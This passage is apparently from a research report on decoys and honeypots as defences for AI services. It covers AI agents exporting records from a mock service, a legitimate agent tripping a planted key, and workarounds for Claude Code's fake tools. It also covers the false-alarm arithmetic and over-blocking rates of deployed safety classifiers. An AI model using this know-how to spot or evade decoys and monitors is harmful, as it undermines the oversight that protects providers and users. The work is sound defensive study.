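*Optional Traps* has the kind of control that the Gingerbread experiments lack. Its target is a mock service holding invented records, with one deliberate weakness, a debugging page that reveals a working key. The first study placed decoys alongside this weakness, including a backup file with a fake key and what looked like an outdated internal service. In both sessions with decoys, an AI agent running on a small model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them all, took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

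The decoys failed because the agent did not need them. The next design therefore included a fake key on the debugging page, where the agent would look for the real one. Anyone who used the fake key lost access for 15 minutes.

The second study tested this design with an even smaller model in 60 sessions, 20 in each of three conditions. With the real key exposed, the agent exported the records in all 20 sessions. It never succeeded when the debugging page was removed or when the page held the planted key. With the planted key, the service also cut off the agent in 19 of the 20 sessions. *Optional Traps* concludes that the repair alone prevented the exports and that deception added detection.

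However, the comparison could not have shown that the decoy prevented anything extra, because the repair alone had reduced successful exports to zero. The agent also had only one weakness to exploit, and the defender knew about it. A decoy is more likely to prevent harm when the defender has missed a weakness. The Gingerbread applications had such weaknesses, but there was no blocking control. The two studies therefore do not show whether deception prevents more harm than repairs and ordinary blocking combined.

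A third study tested whether the response was fast and blocked only the attacker. An attacker with a valid key logged in to a decoy server on Google Cloud, and the service refused the attacker's next attempt to export records no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single run with little traffic, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how it would perform on a busy service.

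The fourth study produced a false alarm that matters more for production. A legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page, used the planted key it found there instead, and lost its access. In another run, a legitimate agent ignored the same bait. Two runs cannot show how common the mistake is, and the agent that made it used a model with only 4 billion parameters. But the case shows that an honest user's agent may use a planted key that the user would leave alone. *Optional Traps* recommends treating the use of a planted key as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with short, easily reversed suspensions.

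In the study of relays, strangers used one leaked API key to generate 100 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. A working key costs its owner money and helps whoever uses it, so a defender who only wants an alert would plant one that doesn't work.

### Fake tools in Claude Code

The fake tools in Claude Code are unusual because Anthropic built them into a product with many honest users. The setting became public on 31 March 2026, after Anthropic accidentally published the program's readable source code in a software package.

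According to alex000kim, the program can add a short field to its requests to get the fake tools from Anthropic's server. It does this only if that version of the program includes the feature, the user is working from the command line, the requests go directly to Anthropic, and a switch that Anthropic controls remotely is on.

The leaked code shows that Anthropic had prepared the decoy and how the program would request it. The part that creates the fake tools runs on Anthropic's servers and was not in the leak, so the leaked code does not show what the tools look like, how often the server inserted them or which customers, if any, had the switch turned on. Nobody has published evidence that the fake tools made a competitor's model worse. A direct test would train one copy of a model on recorded traffic and another on the same traffic with the fake tools removed, then compare how well the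 two copies use real tools.

The decoy would also have been easy to avoid. Someone recording traffic could delete the field before the request reached Anthropic, or turn off the program's experimental features with a single setting. A competitor who used Anthropic's developer kit instead of the command-line program would never have triggered it. alex000kim estimates that anyone serious about copying the model could find these workarounds in about an hour with the source code, and thinks Anthropic's real protection probably comes from the law.

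None of the four conditions requires suspicious behavior from the user, although Anthropic could have limited the remote switch to chosen accounts. If it was on for everyone, honest programmers were also using a model whose instructions listed nonexistent tools. The model might have ignored these tools or wasted time trying to use them, but no published measurements show which it did.

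## Conventional honeypots from experiments to large deployments

Some decoys that security teams plant in ordinary computer networks have moved from controlled tests to live use. They are the closest precedent for a decoy that must work among many attackers and far more honest users. In controlled tests, researchers could compare attacks with and without decoys. Live deployments faced real attackers, but their operators seldom had anything to compare the results with.

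### Professional attackers on networks with decoys

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) summarises the best-known controlled tests. Ferguson-Walter led research on deception at the US National Security Agency and recommends decoys to network owners. The attackers in these tests were red teamers, professionals whom organisations pay to break into their networks and report weaknesses.

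The earliest test was a case study of one three-person team that attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The team thought aloud while the researchers recorded them. Their task was to map the network, find interesting content and copy it out. The decoys were simple imitations of computers.

In the first exercise, the team did not know about the decoys. Decoys made up 19 per cent of the machines on that part of the network but received 83 per cent of the exploits (attempts to break in through a software flaw), about 21 times as many per decoy as per real machine. Many exploits failed, and the team blamed its own typing or tools rather than suspecting the machines.

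The decoys' attraction may not have been 21, because the real machines may not have been equivalent targets. The team targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable, which at the time were those running Windows XP. If a larger share of the decoys than of the real machines appeared to run XP, the figure may reflect a preference for XP machines. The team may also have raised the count by retrying failed exploits on the same decoys.

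Before the second exercise, the researchers told the team about the decoys, but the team still could not identify them. It switched from XP machines to Windows 7 machines, although both kinds included real machines and decoys. In the third exercise, the researchers gave the same warning but removed the decoys. The team spent a lot of time looking for fakes, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys, and never worked out that there were none.

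For the last exercise, the team received the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. It then knew what set off an alert and avoided detection, but it had to use slower, older methods and stop sending traffic over the network. Ferguson-Walter regards this as a gain for the defenders, who would have more time to find the intruders. The case study could not measure that gain because it had only three participants, who learned from each exercise, and no comparison network without decoys.

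### The Tularosa and Moonraker studies

The Tularosa Study was much larger, with more than 130 professionals who averaged eight years in cyber security. Each worked alone on a test network, using a standard laptop. On the first day, some participants' networks had 50 real machines, while others had the same 50 plus 50 decoys. Within each group, the researchers told some participants "There may be deception on the network" and told the rest nothing, which made four conditions.

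Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine. When decoys were present, successful uses of EternalBlue, the exploit participants used most, fell by 65 per cent, and failed uses doubled. An ordinary intrusion detection system also raised 42 per cent more alerts per participant, although alerts on the real machines fell by 44 per cent.

But the decoys were hardly more attractive than the real machines. They made up half the machines and received 52 per cent of the commands that named a particular machine, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The decoys seem to have worked mainly by doubling the number of targets. Spreading the same number of EternalBlue attempts evenly over twice as many machines would have halved participants' successes, so the extra targets could account for most of the 65 per cent drop.

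Ferguson-Walter acknowledges that the extra targets made the task longer and harder, but argues that this is part of how decoys work. The researchers considered replacing 25 of the 50 real machines with decoys, but decided against it because they wanted to compare attacks on the same real machines, and because defenders normally add decoys without removing anything. Another group with 50 extra machines that were real but worthless would have shown how much of the effect depended on deception.

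Few defenders of larger networks can afford a decoy for every real machine. With one decoy for every 100 real machines, and both equally attractive to attackers, the decoys would draw about 1 per cent of the attacks. Even if each decoy were 21 times as attractive as a real machine, they would draw only 17 per cent.

Detection holds up better than diversion because one contact is enough to raise an alert. With the same one decoy per 100 machines, an attacker who tries 100 machines at random has a 63 per cent chance of touching at least one decoy, while one who tries only five has a 5 per cent chance. A sparse set of decoys can therefore expose attackers who search widely, but it will miss most of those who already know which machines they want.

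The warning about deception made the decoys more effective. Among participants who faced decoys, those who were warned misidentified 45 per cent more machines and targeted twice as many decoys. Of the participants with neither decoys nor a warning, 53 per cent tried to use stolen credentials, compared with 25 per cent of those with both. This second comparison does not separate the effect of the warning from that of the decoys. The warning was also vague, and Ferguson-Walter reports that participants understood "deception" in different ways.

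A later test on a web application had a more mixed result. In *Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020), Sahin, Hébert and Santana de Oliveira ran a hacking contest on a company's internal training platform and told participants about the traps. The warning made the traps less effective at detecting attacks. But 85 per cent of the participants who solved the challenge said they had changed their strategy, most often by avoiding automated attacks, and this extra caution slowed them down.

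The Moonraker Study tested deception on individual computers rather than across a network. Ferguson-Walter reports that significantly fewer participants completed the task when deception was present, and that those who did took longer. They spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines. The study may have understated the delay, because comparing only those who finished would leave out the slowest participants if deception stopped them from finishing.

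Participants in the Tularosa Study had one day on each of two networks. Only 12 per cent said their usual jobs last one or two days, and more than half said a week or more. The short time probably made them less cautious. It also gave them little chance to learn about the decoys. Few correctly identified one, and none seemed to use that knowledge to avoid others. An attacker who can spend months on a real network, or on an AI service, has many more chances to learn.

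The Tularosa network also had no defenders, so nothing happened to participants who set off alerts. On a real network, a security team might have removed them after the first alert, which would have made the decoys more useful. But attackers who expected such a response might have moved more carefully and set off fewer alerts. The participants were all paid American professionals, and most normally worked in teams. Ferguson-Walter accepts that criminals may behave differently, and doubts that anyone will run a rigorous experiment on them.

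### A contest and a live website

The Tularosa decoys imitated whole computers, but defenders can also plant decoy tokens inside a real website. Han, Kheir and Balzarotti, in *Evaluation of Deception-Based Web Attacks Detection* (2017), tested such tokens in a contest and on a website in daily use. A program between the website and its visitors added the tokens to outgoing pages and removed them from visitors' requests, so the website itself needed no changes.

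The traps included extra cookies, hidden fields in forms, login details in the page's code, and fake pages listed in a file that websites provide for search engines. Ordinary users don't see these or have any reason to alter them. Someone looking for weaknesses might change a hidden value, which would raise an alert. Some of the traps then returned a realistic database error to keep the attacker busy with a flaw that did not exist.

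The contest ran for eight hours in September 2016. The 150 participants, a mix of security students and professionals, attacked an online shop that contained 15 "flags", which they could reach by exploiting real weaknesses. Eighty-four participants set off at least one of the 12 traps. Only 25 found a flag, and 16 of those also set off a trap, 14 of them before finding their first flag. The other nine, or 36 per cent of those who found a flag, set off no traps.

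Because so few participants succeeded, the 36 per cent figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 18 to 57 per cent. Setting off a trap was also a weak predictor of success. The traps caught 64 per cent of the participants who found a flag and 54 per cent of those who did not.

The placement of the traps may have both understated and overstated how well they would work elsewhere. Han and colleagues put none on the order and payment pages, where many of the flags were, because they wanted to catch attackers early and the organisers had asked them not to interfere with the contest. More traps might have caught some of the nine, although Han and colleagues warn that too many could reveal that the site uses deception.

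However, 56 of the 84 participants set off a trap on the user agreement page. This page was itself a puzzle, with code that made visitors wait an hour before entering the shop. Participants had to tamper with the page to skip the wait, and its two traps were placed where they would do so. Few real websites give every attacker a reason to tamper with the first page. The contestants also had no reason to avoid detection, so Han and colleagues expect that real attackers would probably set off fewer traps.

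The live test ran from December 2016 to June 2017, with similar traps on a company's internet-accessible project website. During those seven months, 258 employees logged in and none set off an alert. All four alerts came from one outside address that was scanning the site for known weaknesses.

Zero false alarms among 258 people is encouraging, but the sample is small for a claim about a large service. The true rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent of users over seven months, or more than 11,000 people on a service with a million users. The employees also used ordinary browsers, which do not display the traps. An AI agent that reads a page's code can see them and might set one off by mistake, as the legitimate agent in *Optional Traps* did.

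Han and colleagues measured how many attackers the traps catch in the contest, which had no honest users, and how many honest users the traps trouble on the website, which had only one known attacker. They therefore could not measure precision, the share of alerts that are real misuse, on a site with realistic numbers of attackers and honest users.

They split the experiment because the live site was unlikely to attract enough skilled human attackers. Most automated attacks would not have helped, because a script that targets a known weakness sends only the request it needs and touches nothing else. The same would be true of a script that tries stolen API keys against an AI service, unless a fake key were on its list.

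### Microsoft's fake companies

Microsoft has used decoys on a far larger scale, and took them to attackers instead of waiting for attackers to find them. In a 2024 talk, Ross Bevington, who calls himself the company's "Head of Deception", described fake organisations that Microsoft had built in its own cloud. According to Techzine's *Microsoft builds fake IT environments to lure hackers*, these organisations had thousands of user accounts, internal messages and shared files. Microsoft looked for phishing sites, which imitate a login page to steal passwords, and entered the login details of its fake employees. It left these accounts without a second login check so that a thief could get in with the password alone.

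Techzine reports that Microsoft monitored about 25,000 phishing sites a day and gave fake login details to 20 per cent of them. Attackers used the details in about 5 per cent of those cases.

| Stage | Sites per day | Share of monitored sites |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites that Microsoft monitored | 25,000 | 100% |
| Sites that received fake login details | 5,000 | 20% |
| Sites where attackers used the details | 250 | 1% |

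The last figure assumes that the 5 per cent applies only to sites that received the fake details. If it applied to all the monitored sites, the total would be 1,250 a day. Another account of the talk, from CyberInsider, supports the lower figure. It reports that about 200 different internet addresses logged in each day. The two numbers are not exactly comparable, because an attacker can use several addresses and some of the 200 may have been returning visitors.

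Thi Tran, a cyber security researcher quoted in Techopedia's *Why Microsoft is Deploying Honeypots to Catch Threat Actors*, also arrives at about 250 sites a day. Tran calls the success rate low and concludes that Microsoft needs to combine the method with others. One per cent is very little for a defence meant to stop phishing directly, but for collecting intelligence, 250 sites a day would give Microsoft more than 90,000 chances a year to watch an attacker at work. Microsoft recorded the attackers' addresses, tools and habits, which other security teams could use to protect real customers. No public figure shows how many thefts this prevented.

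Most of the loss occurred before any attacker saw a decoy, because CAPTCHAs and other checks against automated visitors blocked Microsoft from the remaining 80 per cent of sites. If the phishers installed these checks themselves, as seems likely, the more careful ones were the hardest to reach, and the 5 per cent comes from the less careful ones. The count also excludes sites that Microsoft had not found, so the decoys reached less than 20 per cent of all phishing sites.

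Accounts of the talk differ on how long the decoys fooled attackers. Techzine reports that attackers took 30 days to realise they were in a fake organisation, while CyberInsider gives an average of 20 days. If attackers caught on at a constant rate, an average of 20 days would mean that 95 per cent of those still fooled on one day were still fooled the next.

The attackers may also have been attacking other targets during those 20 days, so the figure doesn't show how long the decoy delayed them. A phisher can be logged in to a fake company while robbing several real ones, unlike a beetle, which cannot feed on a trap plant and the main crop at the same time. The hours spent on the decoy would be a better measure of delay, and the number of real accounts that the same attackers broke into during those weeks would be better still. The same applies to AI services, where one person can run many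 accounts at once.

The decoys also needed constant work. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft replaced the fake companies and their login details every two weeks so that attackers would not recognise them. Roger Grimes, who worked for Microsoft for 11 years, says in TechNewsWorld's *Microsoft Turns Honeypot Into Sour Grapes for Web Marauders* that most such projects use one or a few decoys and that the average organisation has no time for this research. Microsoft could work at this scale because it runs the cloud that hosts the fake companies and already tracks phishing for its customers. A large AI provider has similar advantages, since it runs the service under attack and sees all its users' traffic.

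### The UK's national trials

In August 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asked organisations to help it find out how well decoys work across a whole country. Infosecurity Magazine reported targets of at least 5,000 decoys on the public internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks and 200,000 in cloud systems. The NCSC also wanted two million planted tokens, which it calls honeytokens.

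According to UKAuthority, the NCSC wanted to learn from the trials whether decoys reveal intruders already inside a network, whether they keep finding new ones, and whether attackers change their behaviour when they know decoys are in use nationally. It planned to collect evidence from the participants, run its own experiments and publish the results.

The NCSC published its early findings in December 2025. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, the trials involved 121 organisations and 14 companies that sell decoys, and included 10 product trials. To reach the target for planted tokens, the 121 organisations would have needed to plant more than 16,000 each on average. Most of the organisations thought decoys could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of threat. But the NCSC found a lack of outcome-based measures, so its positive verdict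 rested largely on the participants' opinions.

It also found practical problems that short experiments tend to miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that badly configured decoys may fail to detect attacks, give defenders a false sense of security or help attackers get in. Decoys need regular adjustment as the network changes. In an eight-hour contest, the network hardly changes, and the traps' designers are there to maintain them. Buyers also had trouble comparing products because sellers used the same terms in different ways.

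About 90 per cent of the organisations preferred not to reveal that they used decoys. The NCSC pointed to evidence that attackers become less confident when they know decoys are in use, which fits the Tularosa results. Secrecy may still make sense for an organisation that mainly wants to detect intruders, because the traps in the SunDEW contest worked less well on people who knew about them. An organisation that mainly wants to slow attackers down has more to gain from announcing its decoys.

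Outcomes are hard to measure on real networks because alert counts leave out intruders who never touched a decoy. Defenders learn about these intruders only if something else catches them. Han and colleagues avoided this problem in their contest, where every participant was an attacker and the flags showed who had succeeded.

To show that decoys reduce harm, the NCSC would also need similar organisations without decoys, and probably far more than 121 organisations in all. Suppose that half of 121 organisations, chosen at random, had decoys, and that one in ten organisations had a serious intrusion each year. If the decoys made no difference, each half would have about six intrusions a year, and even a fall from six to three could easily be due to chance. Hired attackers could supply more cases, but they may not behave like criminals, which is also a weakness of the Tularosa Study.

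Governments are already recommending decoys without waiting for such results. In September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued its first guidance on them, a 22-page document for operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) reports that the guidance grew out of discussions with the agency's own penetration testers and the staff who search networks for intruders. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, described decoys as a cheap and reliable way to detect attackers already inside a network. The controlled tests support this use better than any other, since every Tularosa participant who faced decoys set off an alert before breaking into a real machine.

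### Contact, delay, detection and successful attacks

The larger the deployment, the less its operators could show about whether attacks failed.

| Study or deployment | Contact with decoys | Delay | Detection | Fewer successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case study, 3 people | 83% of exploits in the first exercise | Slower methods in the last exercise, no figure | Alerts avoided in the last exercise | No comparison group |
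| Tularosa, more than 130 people | 52% of commands that named a machine | Slower progress, partly from extra targets | Alert before any real machine fell | EternalBlue successes down 65% |
| Moonraker | 3.5 times as many minutes as on real machines | Longer time to finish | No figure | Fewer people completed the task |
| Han and colleagues, contest | 84 of 150 people | Not measured | 16 of 25 successful attackers | No comparison group |
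| Han and colleagues, live website | One scanning address | Not measured | No false alarms among 258 users, detection rate unknown | Not measured |
| Microsoft | About 250 of 25,000 sites a day | 20 or 30 days before attackers noticed | Attackers' addresses and tools | No figure |
| NCSC, 121 organisations | No figure | No figure | Participants' opinions | No figure |

Only Tularosa and Moonraker compared attackers who faced deception with attackers who did not, so only they could show that fewer attacks succeeded. An AI provider could run a similar comparison in production by randomly choosing a decoy reply or an ordinary refusal when its filters flag a conversation. It could keep each account in the same group for all later conversations and have reviewers check how often each group eventually obtained harmful content. With enough flagged accounts, the provider could measure a difference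 too small to detect with 121 organisations.

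## Reach and false alarms in production traffic

A deployed service has thousands of honest users for every hostile one, so a decoy that rarely misleads an honest user can still produce mostly false alerts. The share of its alerts that are real misuse (precision) depends heavily on the share of traffic that is misuse (the base rate).

### Why most alerts can be false

Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of hostile conversations that trigger an alert, and *f* the share of honest conversations that do. Then:

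precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A hypothetical service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is hostile, and puts a bait question in all of them. If users take the bait in half the hostile conversations and 0.1 per cent of the rest, the service gets 5,000 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones a day, a precision of about 5 per cent. In a laboratory test with 100 hostile and 100 harmless conversations, the same bait would probably produce about 50 true alerts and no false ones, so its precision would look perfect.

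*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a system's performance. The same is true of the bait. Precision would rise only to 9 per cent if every hostile user took the bait, but to 83 per cent if false alarms were cut by 99 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, no more than about 1 honest conversation in 20,000 could trigger one.

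A hundred million conversations a day is a modest figure for the largest services. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives ChatGPT more than 1 billion weekly users and more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At ten messages per conversation, that would be 250 million conversations a day. The message count is probably out of date. It matches the 18 billion a week that Panto, which also compiles usage statistics, gives for July 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

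### A classifier before the decoy

A provider can improve precision by showing the decoy only to users a classifier has already flagged. Suppose the classifier catches 90 per cent of the hostile conversations and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the honest ones. The decoy then appears in 9,000 hostile conversations and about 500,000 honest ones. If the same proportions respond to it as before, the decoy produces 4,500 true alerts and about 500 false ones, and precision rises to about 90 per cent.

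That figure covers only the alerts. Of all conversations with a decoy, fewer than 2 per cent were hostile. This may be acceptable for a bait question, which adds only one turn to an honest user's conversation. But if the decoy were a plausible false answer, it would appear in half a million honest conversations a day. It would be safer to ask the bait question first and give false answers only to users who take the bait, which would reduce that number to about 500.

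The calculation also assumes that the two stages err independently, so that an honest user whom the classifier has wrongly flagged is no likelier than anyone else to take the bait. That is doubtful. The classifier will tend to flag toxicologists, security students and crime novelists, who have good reasons to answer a probing question about their subject in detail. Precision falls quickly if they do:

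| Wrongly flagged honest users who take the bait | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 90% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 47% |
| 5% | 25,000 | 15% |
| 20% | 100,000 | 4% |

In the last row, the classifier flags every honest user who would take the bait, so adding it does not improve precision.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how far the errors of two detectors overlap. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they compared classifiers built from language models with a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the protected model already produces internally. On about 7,000 attempts to extract weapons information, the scores of two language-model classifiers were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with those of the better classifier. Adding the probe to the better classifier also stopped more attacks than adding the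 other classifier did, even though the probe takes far less compute.

A second stage therefore helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. A bait question produces new evidence because the user has to write another message. But if a judge model bases its verdict mainly on the subject of that message, it may repeat the classifier's mistake. The correlations come from attack attempts, so they do not measure how often two detectors wrongly flag the same honest user.

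*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses another approach, which is to wait for more than one signal instead of acting on every alarm. In the example without a classifier, alerting only after a user takes two baits would leave 2,500 true alerts and 100 false ones. This again assumes that a user's responses to the two baits are independent. A chemistry teacher who answers one probing question will probably answer the next, so there would likely be more than 100 false alerts.

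Providers can also use an account's history to decide whether to show it decoys. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. Limiting decoys to such accounts would raise the base rate of misuse among the people who see them, but it would miss attackers who open a new account for each attempt.

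### What a small test can prove

If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* harmless conversations, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be only about 5 per cent.

HoneyTrap's test set has 100 harmless conversations, so even a result with no false alarms shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3 per cent. On a hypothetical service with 100 million harmless conversations a day, a 3 per cent rate would mean 3 million false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless conversations if none triggers a false alarm, or about 47,000 if one does. These conversations must also be a fair sample of what users send. A test using only recipe requests, for example, would reveal little about how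 often the detector wrongly flags pharmacists.

Measuring the hit rate takes far fewer test cases than measuring the false-alarm rate. If 50 of 100 hostile users take the bait, the true share is probably between 40 and 60 per cent, which would put precision on the service between 4 and 6 per cent. Existing tests of decoys have therefore concentrated on the hit rate, although it has less effect on precision.

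*Constitutional Classifiers (2025)* reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from live traffic. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. A sample of that size would be too small to measure the refusal rate of the newer system described by Cunningham and colleagues, which refuses 0.05 per cent of queries, or two or three in 5,000.

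### How deployed classifiers behave on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues tested the new system on live traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They ran it as a "shadow deployment", in which the system records its decisions without affecting users. It covers requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also give live refusal rates for three earlier designs:

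| System | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million test queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

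The jailbreak rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the differences between the last three systems could be due to chance. The refusal rates come from far more data, but they are not quite false-alarm rates, because some refused queries may have been harmful.

Precision, the share of refusals that are correct, cannot exceed the base rate divided by the share of traffic refused. If 1 query in 10,000 sought help with such weapons, at most 20 per cent of the refusals could be correct; at 1 in a million, the limit would be 0.2 per cent. Serious attempts to build these weapons are presumably much rarer than misuse in general, so most of the people this system stops are probably honest, despite its very low refusal rate.

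Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two designs so that each refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both refused a smaller share of live traffic, but one refused nearly twice as much as the other. Two systems with the same false-alarm rate in a test can therefore affect very different numbers of real users.

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows how rates can also get worse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by adding whole code repositories to ordinary requests and to attacks. Three of the probes responded very differently:

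| How the probe scores a prompt | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring run of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

A probe that averages scores across all tokens misses a single harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. A probe that reacts to the highest-scoring tokens raises more false alarms on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance of one. Scoring short runs of tokens avoids most of both problems. The first two probes had almost the same false-alarm rate on short prompts, but the one that reacts to the highest-scoring tokens would flag four out of five long harmless prompts, which a test limited to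 short prompts would not have revealed.

The third probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, raised far more false alarms on harmless questions about security. It flagged 6.7 per cent of short questions, such as a request to explain a famous data breach, and 11.5 per cent of longer conversations. The rates for the longer conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the set contained only 61 of them. If so, the probe flagged seven, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 22 per cent.

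Kramár and colleagues accepted these errors deliberately. In setting the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times as bad as one on a harmless security question, and ten times as bad as a missed attack. This makes sense for a service with few security specialists among its users, but those specialists get most of the false alarms. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. The error rates above come from tests, not from that deployment.

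A low average diversion rate can hide much higher rates in some subjects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to an older model. It reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted diverted requests as failures, the model's overall score hardly changed, from 75.1 to 74.9 per cent. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions, however, fell from 93 to 56 per cent, because the safeguards had diverted more than a third of these harmless questions.

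This was partly by design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release it sooner and refine the classifier later. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85 per cent. The earlier classifier had therefore diverted many requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer.

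Anthropic calls this deliberate over-blocking a "safety margin". In security, it blocks a large fraction of low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, to reduce the chance of letting something worse through. Closing a gap in the safeguards can widen this margin. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

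A safety margin is tolerable when the service tells users it has switched models, because they can rephrase the request or use another tool. It would be a poor trigger for secret decoys, because in June 2026 a decoy with the same trigger would have given false answers to almost everyone who asked about biology.

OpenAI has published less about its live error rates. *Path to Astra* warns that extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks that do not appear to involve security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed results on difficult conversations based on production data, but warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Because OpenAI chose cases that its earlier models had handled badly, the results can help compare models but not estimate how many users a safeguard will affect.

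### How common misuse is

A provider needs the base rate to calculate precision, and the public figures give only a rough idea of it. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That was nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
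| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The rise in bans does not mean that misuse grew eightfold. In August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also listed breaches of its commercial terms and of its rules on which countries it serves. One operator can also lose thousands of accounts, and some banned accounts may have sent only a few messages.

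The base rate also varies widely with the kind of misuse. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, or more than 1.6 million a day. A decoy aimed at bulk copying would therefore have a far higher base rate than one aimed at people seeking chemical weapons, and could still be useful with many more false alarms.

OpenAI reports on misuse mainly through case studies. In the roughly 20 months to October 2025, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). The networks might include a few hundred accounts or many thousands, so their share of ChatGPT's traffic can't be calculated from this count.

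Anthropic's appeals give some idea of how often bans are mistaken. If everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won, 0.4 per cent of the bans in early 2026 would have been wrong. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true figure is probably in between, since spammers have little reason to appeal and some honest users do not bother.

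A decoy produces even less information, because people who receive a convincing false answer do not know there is anything to appeal. The provider would therefore have to look for its own mistakes.

### Computing and human review

Computing costs need not prevent a provider from using decoys widely. Screening every conversation is the expensive part, and providers have found ways to do it cheaply. In the newest Anthropic system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to the larger classifier. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a similar way. The combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was wide.

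The decoys themselves add little computing cost if only flagged users receive them. In the example, a separate model would have to write decoys for about 0.5 per cent of conversations. Running several models on every conversation, as HoneyTrap does, would take far more computing. Some providers pay for constant monitoring when they think the risk justifies it. OpenAI checks all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, which it says has a "significant compute cost".

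The cost of human review is harder to reduce. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. If each alert took five minutes, the 105,000 alerts from a decoy shown to everyone would need nearly 1,100 reviewers working eight hours a day, who would read 21 alerts for every real case. If only users flagged by the classifier saw the decoy, the 5,000 alerts would need about 52 reviewers, and nine in ten would be real. But if 5 per cent of the wrongly flagged users responded to the decoy, about 300 reviewers would be needed.

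Reviewers could estimate precision, the share of alerts that are real, from a random sample of a few hundred alerts. Finding missed attacks would take much more work. In the example, the classifier misses 1,000 hostile conversations among the more than 99 million it does not flag, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of those to find one.

### Reach and precision for planted tokens

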